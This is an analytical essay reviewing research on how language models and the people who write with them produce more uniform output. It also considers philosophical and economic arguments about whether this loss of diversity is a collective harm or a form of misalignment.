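In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests people sent to GPT-4, more than half of them for creative content. They chose 100 of these and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were in meaning.

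Jiang and colleagues found that one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, averaged 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add little variety.

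These scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues note, only as a reference for the scale, that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. When they compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was between 0.70 and 0.72. The least similar pairs of models in *Artificial Hivemind* average about the same, so their scores may show little more than that both models answered the same request.

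Part of the effect remains after this comparison. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Only 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored that high.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, answers from 25 models formed two prominent regions, one around rivers and one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. In 750 answers from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% used a river. One idea dominated and many others were rare, so the answers were even more concentrated than two equal clusters would be.

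Answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the topic favours the hivemind claim. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a model that does so may be imitating them accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers for comparison but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

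An earlier study, Wenger and Kenett's *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), did compare chatbots with people, using the same tests of verbal creativity for both, such as listing unusual uses for an object. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the 22 chatbots individually scored at or slightly above the average of the 102 people on most of the tests. But the chatbots' answers as a group varied much less than the people's, even after Wenger and Kenett allowed for differences in how the answers were structured. They caution that a few creativity tests do not show that models are uniform in all creative work. Still, the result agrees with Thennal D K and Hatzel's comparison of stories by models and by people, and together the two studies are better evidence of convergence than similarity scores alone.

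Users can reduce some of this similarity through prompting. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers that could be classified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and many more answers became hard to classify. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts designed to move models away from obvious ideas, found that such prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but that models from different providers still produced ideas within a shared range, heavily oriented towards digital technology.

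### What convergence implies about the cause

If the narrowing came from separate flaws in each company's reward model, different companies' assistants should have different habits. One might end every story with a wedding while another used the word "galactic" in all of them, so a reader who switched between them would still find some variety. Favourite character names fit this pattern, since they seem to differ between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the river metaphor and the lighthouse stories recur across companies.

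Shared causes explain those recurring habits more easily. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping web text, similar model designs, the common objective of predicting the next token, and similar fine-tuning methods. Raters at different companies may also like the same things. Convergence is therefore some evidence against the idea that each company's model exploits errors specific to its own proxy.

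Similarity between different companies' assistants is weaker evidence against proxy exploitation in general, because companies can share errors as well as tastes. If raters everywhere mistake familiar text for good text, every reward model will learn the same mistake, and training will push every assistant in the same direction. From the outside, the result would look the same as if raters shared a taste for that kind of text.

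The cause is even harder to identify when developers train on text from other companies' models, as Olmo 3's developers did, because an assistant can copy a habit that began with another company's flawed reward. Jiang and colleagues mention contamination from model-written text as one possible reason for the similarities they found. They did not compare base models with tuned ones, so their results do not show that preference tuning is responsible.

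A better test would start with base models from several companies, trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release. If the river were already as common in their output as it is in that of today's assistants, the likely cause would be their training text. If it became much more common after tuning on new human judgements, with no model-written examples, the cause would more likely be what raters have in common.

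Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reward models give similar scores to equally good answers. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and another 25 judge each of 500 pairs. People often disagreed about which answer was better. The researchers compared these judgements with scores from six leading public reward models and from language models acting as judges. The scores tracked the average human rating less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

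Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people, on average, like equally. Training on such scores would favour one good answer over another that people like just as much, and a weak KL penalty would exaggerate the difference. But some drop in correlation with human ratings is inevitable when answers are close in quality, because there is less variation to predict. Averages are also less certain when people disagree. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by one point, the average of 25 ratings is still uncertain by about 0.2 points, which matters when the answers being compared differ by only 0.2 or 0.3. Even a reward model that was equally accurate on all answers would therefore appear to do worse on answers that are close in quality or that people disagree about.

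The same ratings could help explain why different companies' assistants converge on similar answers. If all six reward models rate the same answers higher than the 25 people did, that shared error could make the assistants more alike. Errors that differ from one reward model to the next would explain the convergence poorly.

### When people write with a model's help

Similar output from models does not necessarily make human writing similar, since people can reject or rework what a model suggests. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no help, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered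 help.

Access to five ideas raised the ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness by 9.0%, while access to one idea raised them by 5.4% and 3.7%. Usefulness meant how well the story suited its audience and whether it could become a published book. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, while those who had scored high gained little.

The assisted stories were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.87 points higher with one idea and 0.72 points higher with five than with none. Each increase is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores in the unassisted group, though this comparison is rough because the range depends on the two most extreme stories. The assisted stories were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers stayed near what they were given.

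The experiment shows that access to GPT-4's ideas caused the change, but not whether preference tuning was responsible. Doshi and Hauser did not include a base model, and any single source of ideas could make stories more alike if its ideas varied less than the writers' own.

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. For each topic, the writers produced ten essays alone, ten with the base model GPT-3 and ten with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Writers using a model could press a key to get five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The researchers then used another model to reduce each essay to its key points.

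| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the essay written by the model | none | 36% | 32% |
| Similarity among the five suggestions | none | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Similarity between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |

Writers relied on GPT-3 and InstructGPT about equally, accepting a suggestion roughly 70% of the times they requested one. But only InstructGPT made essays significantly more similar to each other than essays written without a model. The parts people wrote themselves were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3, so the extra similarity came from the text the model supplied.

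Of the experiments with people described here, only this one gives direct evidence about tuning. It does not isolate preference tuning, because InstructGPT's training also included supervised fine-tuning and the two models may have differed in other ways. The effect was modest. Similarity between key points was about 8% higher than when people wrote alone, and the InstructGPT essays had the highest typical similarity on seven of the ten topics. Both models are now very old, and each essay took only about 15 minutes, so the study cannot show how daily writing with an assistant affects people.

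de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI and people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives an average effect of d = 0.334, meaning that similarity rose by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen assisted work would be more typical of its group than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59% of the time. Without any effect, the figure would be 50%.

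The effect was larger when people proposed ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they did very open tasks, such as thinking of uses for a paperclip. It also appeared in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and in some studies it persisted when people went on to a new task without AI. But Dolan reports that each of these last two findings rests on only a few studies. Most of the evidence concerns text, so the effect may not extend to music or other arts. The analysis compares work done with and without AI, so it cannot show how much of the effect comes from preference tuning.

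### When a model polishes the prose

An assistant can make writing more uniform even when it contributes no ideas. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues examined more than 880,000 texts. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and measured the variance of the scores. Lower variance means that the texts are more alike in complexity, whether they are simple or complex.

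In a controlled test, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. The instructions were neutral, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. They report that rewriting reduced the variance by 21% to 50%. The largest fall, from 0.0091 to 0.0045, came when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories.

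In the main results, the variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text. One of those falls was only about 18%, slightly below the headline range. The variance rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. Rewriting therefore usually makes style more uniform, but the effect depends on the model and the instruction.

The time trends are separate, weaker evidence. Sourati and colleagues tracked Reddit stories and paper abstracts from 2018 to late 2024, and local news articles from 2018 to late 2023. Variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. However, only the local news showed a significant immediate drop, and variance in the abstracts had already been falling for years.

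In another test, the share of texts that a detector classified as AI-written predicted later changes in variance for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for the news. The Reddit test had to estimate about 40 quantities from only 63 months of data. Changes in who posted or what they wrote about could also have contributed to the trends. The 21% to 50% figure comes from the rewriting test and is not an estimate of how much public writing has changed.

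Uniform style can also hide who wrote a text. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to infer traits such as age, gender, political affiliation and personality from people's writing, then applied them to versions that a model had rewritten. Accuracy, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of about 0.06. For age, it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from guessing. After rewriting, the classifiers were also more likely to mistake authors for older people, men and Democrats.

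Some people will welcome this because it makes it harder for a company or government to profile them. But it is a problem for psychologists who look for signs of depression in how patients write. The size of the loss is uncertain because the classifiers had learned only from original texts, and one trained on rewritten texts might pick up signals that these missed.

A further analysis overstates how many links between words and traits disappeared. For instance, more extraverted people used slightly more pronouns, with a correlation of 0.064 in the original texts and 0.055 after rewriting. Only the first correlation is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same.

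All three models in the rewriting test had been post-trained, and Sourati and colleagues did not compare them with base models. They suggest that both the original training text and raters' preferences favour dominant styles, but their experiments show only the effect of using these assistants.

### Fewer claims than a web search

People also use assistants to find information. If assistants replace other sources and repeat a narrow set of facts, less common knowledge could become harder to come across, which researchers call knowledge collapse. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how many different claims about the world 27 models produced. They asked about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 prompts for each. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

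From these groups they calculated an effective number of claims, which is lower when a few claims dominate. GPT-5 had the highest average of any model, at 2,621 per topic. The first 40 results of a Google search had 3,110, which is 18.7% more. The true gap is probably larger, because the method captured less of the variety in the search results. (The press release, University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), turns the figure round and calls GPT-5 at least 18.7% less varied. By these averages it was about 16% less varied.)

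The comparison applies better to a population than to a single reader. Hardly anyone reads 40 web pages about a topic or asks a chatbot about it in 200 ways, but a large group might do so between them. The study also measured each model separately, so people who use different models could encounter more claims than any one model provides.

In every model family except Qwen, newer versions generally produced a wider range of claims than older ones. Giving a model search results raised the effective number from about 940 to nearly 1,600 on average. Large models produced a narrower range than small ones, perhaps because they repeat well-known facts more often. But Wright and colleagues counted claims whether or not they were true, so some of the small models' variety may have come from mistakes.

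The researchers also compared the models' claims about topics specific to eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. English Wikipedia was significantly better represented for five of the countries, and the local version for none. Someone in one of those five countries who asks about local history in English is therefore likely to get an account closer to the English-language one.

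The study tested only assistants, so it does not show how much preference tuning contributed to the gap with web search. But the newer models' improvement suggests that the range of claims need not keep shrinking as developers continue tuning their models.

### How individual gains can become a group loss

Suppose ten people are looking for a way to stop a river from flooding their town, and the town needs only one good plan. Working alone, each has an independent 30% chance of finding one. An assistant raises each person's chance to 50% but gives them all the same plan. Each person is now more likely to have a good plan, but the town's chance of getting at least one falls from about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰) to 50%.

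No single person has a reason to stop using the assistant. If nine people use it and the tenth works alone, the town's chance rises to 65%, but the tenth person's own chance drops from 50% to 30%. Doshi and Hauser describe their result as a similar social dilemma, in which each writer benefits but the stories as a whole are less varied.

Whether the group loses depends on what it needs. If the ten people each wanted a plan for their own house, the group would be better off on average, because the expected number of good plans would rise from three to five, but all ten people would now succeed or fail together. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, people rated stories one at a time, so the results show that the stories became better and more alike, but not that readers of the whole collection were worse off.

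Economists and computer scientists call reliance on the same system algorithmic monoculture. A common worry is that a shared algorithm works well in normal conditions but fails everywhere at once after an unexpected change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that in decisions such as hiring, a shared algorithm can be harmful even without such a change. An employer that loses its first choice to a competitor has to pick again from the ranking the competitor used, with the same mistakes, whereas a separate assessment might have found a good applicant the algorithm had missed. A shared algorithm can therefore be more accurate than each employer's own judgement and still lead to worse hiring overall.

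These losses may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a bound on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers act on shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture.

Overall welfare can also hide who bears the loss. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies outcome homogenisation, in which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. In its experiments, systems that shared training data reliably produced more outcome homogenisation. Results were mixed for systems built on a shared foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, and depended on the adaptation method. Training after the base model may therefore affect whether shared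 models produce shared failures, but these experiments concerned automated decisions and did not test preference tuning.

The families who want trickster tales face the same problem. Suppose each of five assistants has a 70% chance of telling lighthouse stories by default and a 30% chance of telling trickster tales. If the defaults are independent, a family that tries all five has a 17% chance of finding no trickster tales. If the assistants all share one default, the chance is 70%, and trying the other four doesn't help.

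## Why should variety matter if each answer is good?

Suppose a thousand newly retired people ask an assistant how to spend their time, and it advises nearly all of them to volunteer, walk every day and learn a language. The advice is sound, and most of those who follow it are glad they did, but giving nearly everyone the same advice may still be a problem.

### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known reason to think variety matters in *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). His argument applies to assistants as follows.

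1. People are fallible, and most of what they believe is at best half true.
2. They therefore have to learn which ways of living are worthwhile partly by trying them and by watching others try them.
3. People mostly try ways of living that they have heard of or thought of.
4. An assistant that gives everyone the same advice reduces the range of lives that people hear of and think of.
5. So the assistant makes it harder for people to learn how to live well, even if its advice is good.

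If all the retired people volunteer, nobody finds out whether sharing a house with old friends would have suited people like them better.

Mill thought unity of opinion undesirable unless it came from "the fullest and freest comparison of opposite opinions". Agreement from preference tuning falls well short of that standard, because raters see only a few answers and rate advice without living by it.

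The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Mill asked for free scope for different characters, and an assistant doesn't stop anyone from moving in with friends. How far it narrows people's ideas depends on how much they also learn from family, books and neighbours. Still, Mill worried about pressures weaker than law. He wrote that people lose a main ingredient of happiness when custom rather than their own character governs how they live.

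That worry also limits what Mill's argument can support. An assistant that gave each retired person a random plan would produce a thousand different lives, but the plans would reflect those people's characters no better than the uniform advice did. The argument supports an assistant that helps people work out what they want. It applies more to advice about how to live than to the wording of an email. Bedtime stories fall somewhere in between, since they give children some of their first ideas of what a life can be.

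### Variety in inquiry

A second argument is that variety helps groups solve problems. A group learns only about the options its members test. If they all choose whichever option looks best at the moment, they stop testing the others. Early evidence is sometimes misleading, so the group can settle on a worse option even though each member chose sensibly.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman formally modeled this argument in 2010, using the history of stomach ulcers as an example. Researchers largely gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a 1954 study found no bacteria, and returned to it only in the 1980s.

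Suppose a standard treatment cures half of patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody yet knows the new one is better. If researchers drop the new treatment whenever it cures fewer than half of the first ten patients, they will wrongly drop it about 17% of the time. If five teams each treat ten patients before comparing results, and drop the treatment only if it cured fewer than half of all fifty, the chance of wrongly dropping it falls to about 6%.

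In Zollman's model, researchers explore for longer if they see only some of one another's results, or if they start with extreme beliefs. If both are true, they may never agree, however much evidence there is. Diversity helps when it is transient, lasting long enough for a fair test and then giving way to agreement. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that whatever keeps scientists exploring can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. If the new treatment had cured only 40% of patients, the longer trial would have given it to forty more people than a trial that stopped after ten. Restricting communication is also a poor general policy, because its benefit disappears under many settings of these models.

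*Better than Best* finds in simulations that a group whose members randomly adopt any solution better than their own can outperform a group whose members always copy the best one available. An assistant that recommends the highest-scoring approach to everyone pushes its users towards always copying the best. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many factors known to help groups, including stubborn habits and even errors in passing on information, work by keeping the group diverse for longer before it agrees.

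These results all come from modelling and apply only to questions that are still open. Direct evidence about AI and research is scarce. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) repeats a warning that AI tools could narrow the methods and theories researchers explore, but adds that nobody had directly tested this prediction on agents that carry out whole studies.

### The Hong-Page theorem

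Supporters of diversity often cite a stronger result, a 2004 theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page presented as proof that "diversity trumps ability". Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem has almost no content.

Hong and Page consider a problem with a finite list of possible solutions, one of which is best. A problem-solver is a fixed procedure that starts from any solution and stops at one at least as good. They assume that every procedure sometimes stops short of the best solution, but that for each solution except the best, at least one procedure can move on from it. They also assume that one procedure is better on average than the others. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped.

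The full collection of procedures always reaches the best solution, because whenever one gets stuck, another can continue. Many copies of the best procedure stop where a single copy would, so they sometimes fail to reach the best solution.

Thompson illustrates this with six procedures chosen by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick every procedure at least once, so a group chosen this way solves the problem. Ten thousand rolls will pick the best procedure far more than fifty times, so the best fifty from that pool are all copies of it. The random fifty do better because they include the other five procedures as well as the best one. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as stated and needs the extra condition that no two solutions are equally good.

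Hong and Page supported their claim with a simulation in which ten randomly chosen procedures beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced that result, but also tried groups of ten procedures that differed from one another as much as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups, which is hard to explain if the random groups succeeded because of their diversity.

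Page applied the theorem to hiring, but Thompson objects that employees, unlike copies of a program, divide up the work: ten people painting a house would not all paint the same wall. This objection has less force against applying the theorem to language models, because a thousand users of an assistant that has lost most of its variety get something close to a thousand copies of one procedure. But the theorem still does not show that a more varied assistant would serve them better. It assumes that some procedure can always improve on a solution where others get stuck, and a base model's garbled answers would not meet that condition.

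Hedden and Raghavan (2026) accept in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that several independent algorithms can bring more information to a decision than one of similar quality, and that relying on one tends to favour familiar options over exploration. But they point out that a single algorithm that combines the others can do at least as well, if anyone can build it in practice. Similarly, an assistant could give every user the same answer without narrowing inquiry much if that answer set out several approaches. This would work only if users chose different approaches, and many might take the first one.

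### Influence without persuasion

The argument from autonomy starts with the individual.

1. People choose among the options they are aware of.
2. If an assistant keeps suggesting the same few options, others drop out of view, although nobody has given a reason against them.
3. A choice is less a person's own if something other than reasons has narrowed it.
4. So narrow suggestions can reduce people's autonomy, even when people are happy with what they choose.

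A parent who reads an argument against trickster tales can reject it. A parent who never thinks of trickster tales has nothing to reject.

People's satisfaction is weak evidence against this argument, because preferences adapt to circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* cites Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may come to want less. Families who have heard only lighthouse stories may rate them highly partly because they have come to expect them. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a similar cycle in which limited output shapes users' expectations and norms. It also cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which AI help with communication subtly shifted people's attitudes. The assistant in that experiment favoured one side of a question, so the finding is better evidence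 about slanted suggestions than about repetitive ones.

The third premise is too strong. Every adviser leaves things out, and a friend who recommends two restaurants doesn't threaten anyone's autonomy. An assistant differs from the friend because its users cannot easily tell what it has left out, and they may get the same suggestions from another assistant. An assistant that told parents it was offering one of many kinds of story would avoid much of the objection.

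Autonomy also depends on a different kind of variety from the one that helps inquiry. If the assistant told each of the thousand families one story picked at random, the culture would have more variety but no parent would have more choice. Showing every family the same three ideas and letting them pick would give each parent a choice, even though the answers were identical. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly describes a good assistant as one that, when options are hard to compare, helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better.

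### The case for uniformity

Fairness can require uniform treatment. If two tenants in the same dispute ask about their rights, and the assistant tells only one of them that the eviction is unlawful, it has failed the other. Uniformity also makes faults easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when a single algorithm determines outcomes.

They also reject the common complaint that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. Suppose three candidates compete for two jobs at firms that hire one after the other. One candidate will always be left without a job because there are only two jobs. If every ranking of the candidates is equally likely, each has a one in three chance of missing out, whether the firms share a ranking or use separate ones.

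This defence does not apply to stories, because one family can have a trickster tale without depriving another of one. Hedden and Raghavan themselves acknowledge that separate algorithms would help more people if firms hired everyone above a set score, since there would then be more jobs.

Some philosophers think fairness can require variation. AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, defends adding randomness to algorithmic decisions, drawing on John Broome's view that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that people with weaker claims to a job deserve a chance of getting it. An assistant that can give each family a suitable story also has little need to choose one at random. Fairness is a good reason to give consistent advice about rights or medicines, but it is little reason to give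 every family the same bedtime story or a random one.

Shared standards, such as whether a date puts the day or the month first, also help people understand one another. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science site. The submissions had become more alike in syntax, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches had. A defender of uniformity would consider this close to ideal, since common conventions make code easier to read while the ideas stay different. However, Burtch used embeddings to compare approaches, which may have missed some convergence.

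A culture also benefits from some stories that everybody knows, but people can refer to a common story only if they know that others have heard it. If a thousand parents get similar lighthouse stories and each thinks theirs was written for their own child, they don't know that they have a story in common.

Another objection is that much of the lost variety consisted of errors, as it did in some of Olmo 3's programming results. This is a strong objection to valuing variety regardless of quality, but a weaker one to the arguments above, which assume the answers are good. Errors can also help a group by keeping it exploring, but they do so at the expense of the person who receives the wrong answer.

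Finally, users who want variety can ask for it, but asking works only if the model remains steerable. A parent who dislikes the default story can add a sentence requesting a trickster tale, but will be left with the default if the assistant can't tell a good one.

The defences from fairness and from shared standards both depend partly on steerability. A common default is easier to justify to people it suits badly if they can change it, and some users will have good reasons to depart from a convention. The point about errors does not depend on steerability, because removing mistakes is worthwhile however well the assistant follows instructions.

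Steerability protects autonomy fairly well as long as people know what they can ask for, but it helps inquiry much less. A researcher who wants a good result has no reason to ask for the second most promising approach, even if the field would benefit from someone trying it.

### Is harm to a group misalignment?

Suppose an assistant is steerable and satisfies each user, but people as a group still lose something. Whether this is misalignment depends on what an AI system is supposed to align with.

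If the target of alignment is the user's or developer's preferences, the loss of diversity is an externality, meaning a harm to people other than those who made the choice. For example, if a navigation app sends every driver down the quickest road, together the drivers block it. The town may need road pricing, even though the app did what each driver asked.

An account based on preferences can include the group's loss if people have preferences about it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which supporters use to argue that an AI system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities:

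U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is how much person i values outcome x, and wᵢ is that person's weight. The outcome can include what every other child hears at bedtime, so a system aligned with this sum would have to account for the loss to the culture. Ordinary preference tuning does not supply the information needed to do that. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out, raters usually judge how good an answer is of its kind, such as how well it follows instructions, rather than whether the overall outcome is good.

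Counting preferences about other people's lives is also risky. Some parents might want every child in the country to hear only stories with a moral lesson. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* warns that counting such preferences automatically can restrict other people's freedom.

Gabriel, who wrote that article, therefore looks for fair principles that people with different values could accept. One method is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil would want opportunities for human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out. Parents who did not know whether their family was among the 300 would presumably insist on a steerable assistant. It is less clear that they would insist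 on a varied default, since they might accept a narrow one in return for better stories.

On three accounts of alignment, harm to a group can be misalignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning each system with norms that all its stakeholders negotiate for its social role. An assistant would promote its user's interests without "imposing unreasonable externalities upon others". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* treats an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours users at society's expense, or if it harms society without benefiting anyone. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a transparent system that performs almost perfectly can still be misaligned because it serves one group at the expense of others.

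Applying the words "unreasonable" and "disproportionately" requires judgement. A small loss of variety, like the one Doshi and Hauser measured, may be reasonable in exchange for better stories, but the disappearance of a minority's storytelling tradition would be much harder to justify.

Similarity between companies' assistants poses a further problem for accounts based on roles. If five companies release assistants with the same default, each can fairly say that people would have had plenty of variety if the other four had chosen differently. The norms for an assistant could require it to offer alternatives, but they could hardly require it to differ from products its developer does not control. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* expresses the hope that many AI systems will serve different ends. Convergence between companies makes that less likely, even if every assistant behaves well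 by the standards of its role.

### What depends on the label

If the narrowing is misalignment, the developer has built a faulty product and is the obvious one to fix it. If it is an externality, people are more likely to look to governments or industry bodies for a fix. But a developer can still be responsible for harm from a product that works as intended, just as a factory owner is responsible for the factory's smoke. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that developers have moral duties to everyone their products affect.

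In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers have more specific duties to people who rely on an assistant over time. Like a trustee, a developer would owe them loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and could breach these duties without harming anyone. Candour might, for example, mean telling parents that most families hear much the same story. But developers would owe these duties to individual users, and Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work, so the account offers little help with harm to a whole culture.

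Calling the loss of diversity "misalignment" can lead people to expect that a more accurate reward model would fix it, but scoring single answers better would not remove a purely collective harm. Developers would need objectives and tests that cover many answers at once. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that many choices relevant to alignment appear only in the distribution of answers a model gives in use, and that audits based on other text can miss failures. Regarding narrowing as misalignment gives a company a reason to sample its assistant's answers on a large scale before release. If the company regards it as an externality instead, it may leave that job to outsiders, who know much less about what users ask and receive.

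A company could also address the loss of variety without retraining the model, by designing its assistant to ask what a family enjoys, offer several ideas or avoid repeating itself. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who repeatedly use either a shared assistant or a personalised one, and works out when personalisation keeps their writing different from one another's. Personalisation would do less for autonomy if it only gave each family more of what it already liked.

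Competition alone may not help much. As with the employers in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, what suits each company can make the overall result worse. A company whose assistant told stranger stories might lose users to a rival whose stories seemed slightly better when judged one at a time. Hedden and Raghavan mention a proposal by critics of monoculture to make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending. Such a rule would do little for the 300 families if several companies shared the market but their assistants all told the lighthouse story. Regulators would have to consider how much the products differ as well as how many companies sell them.
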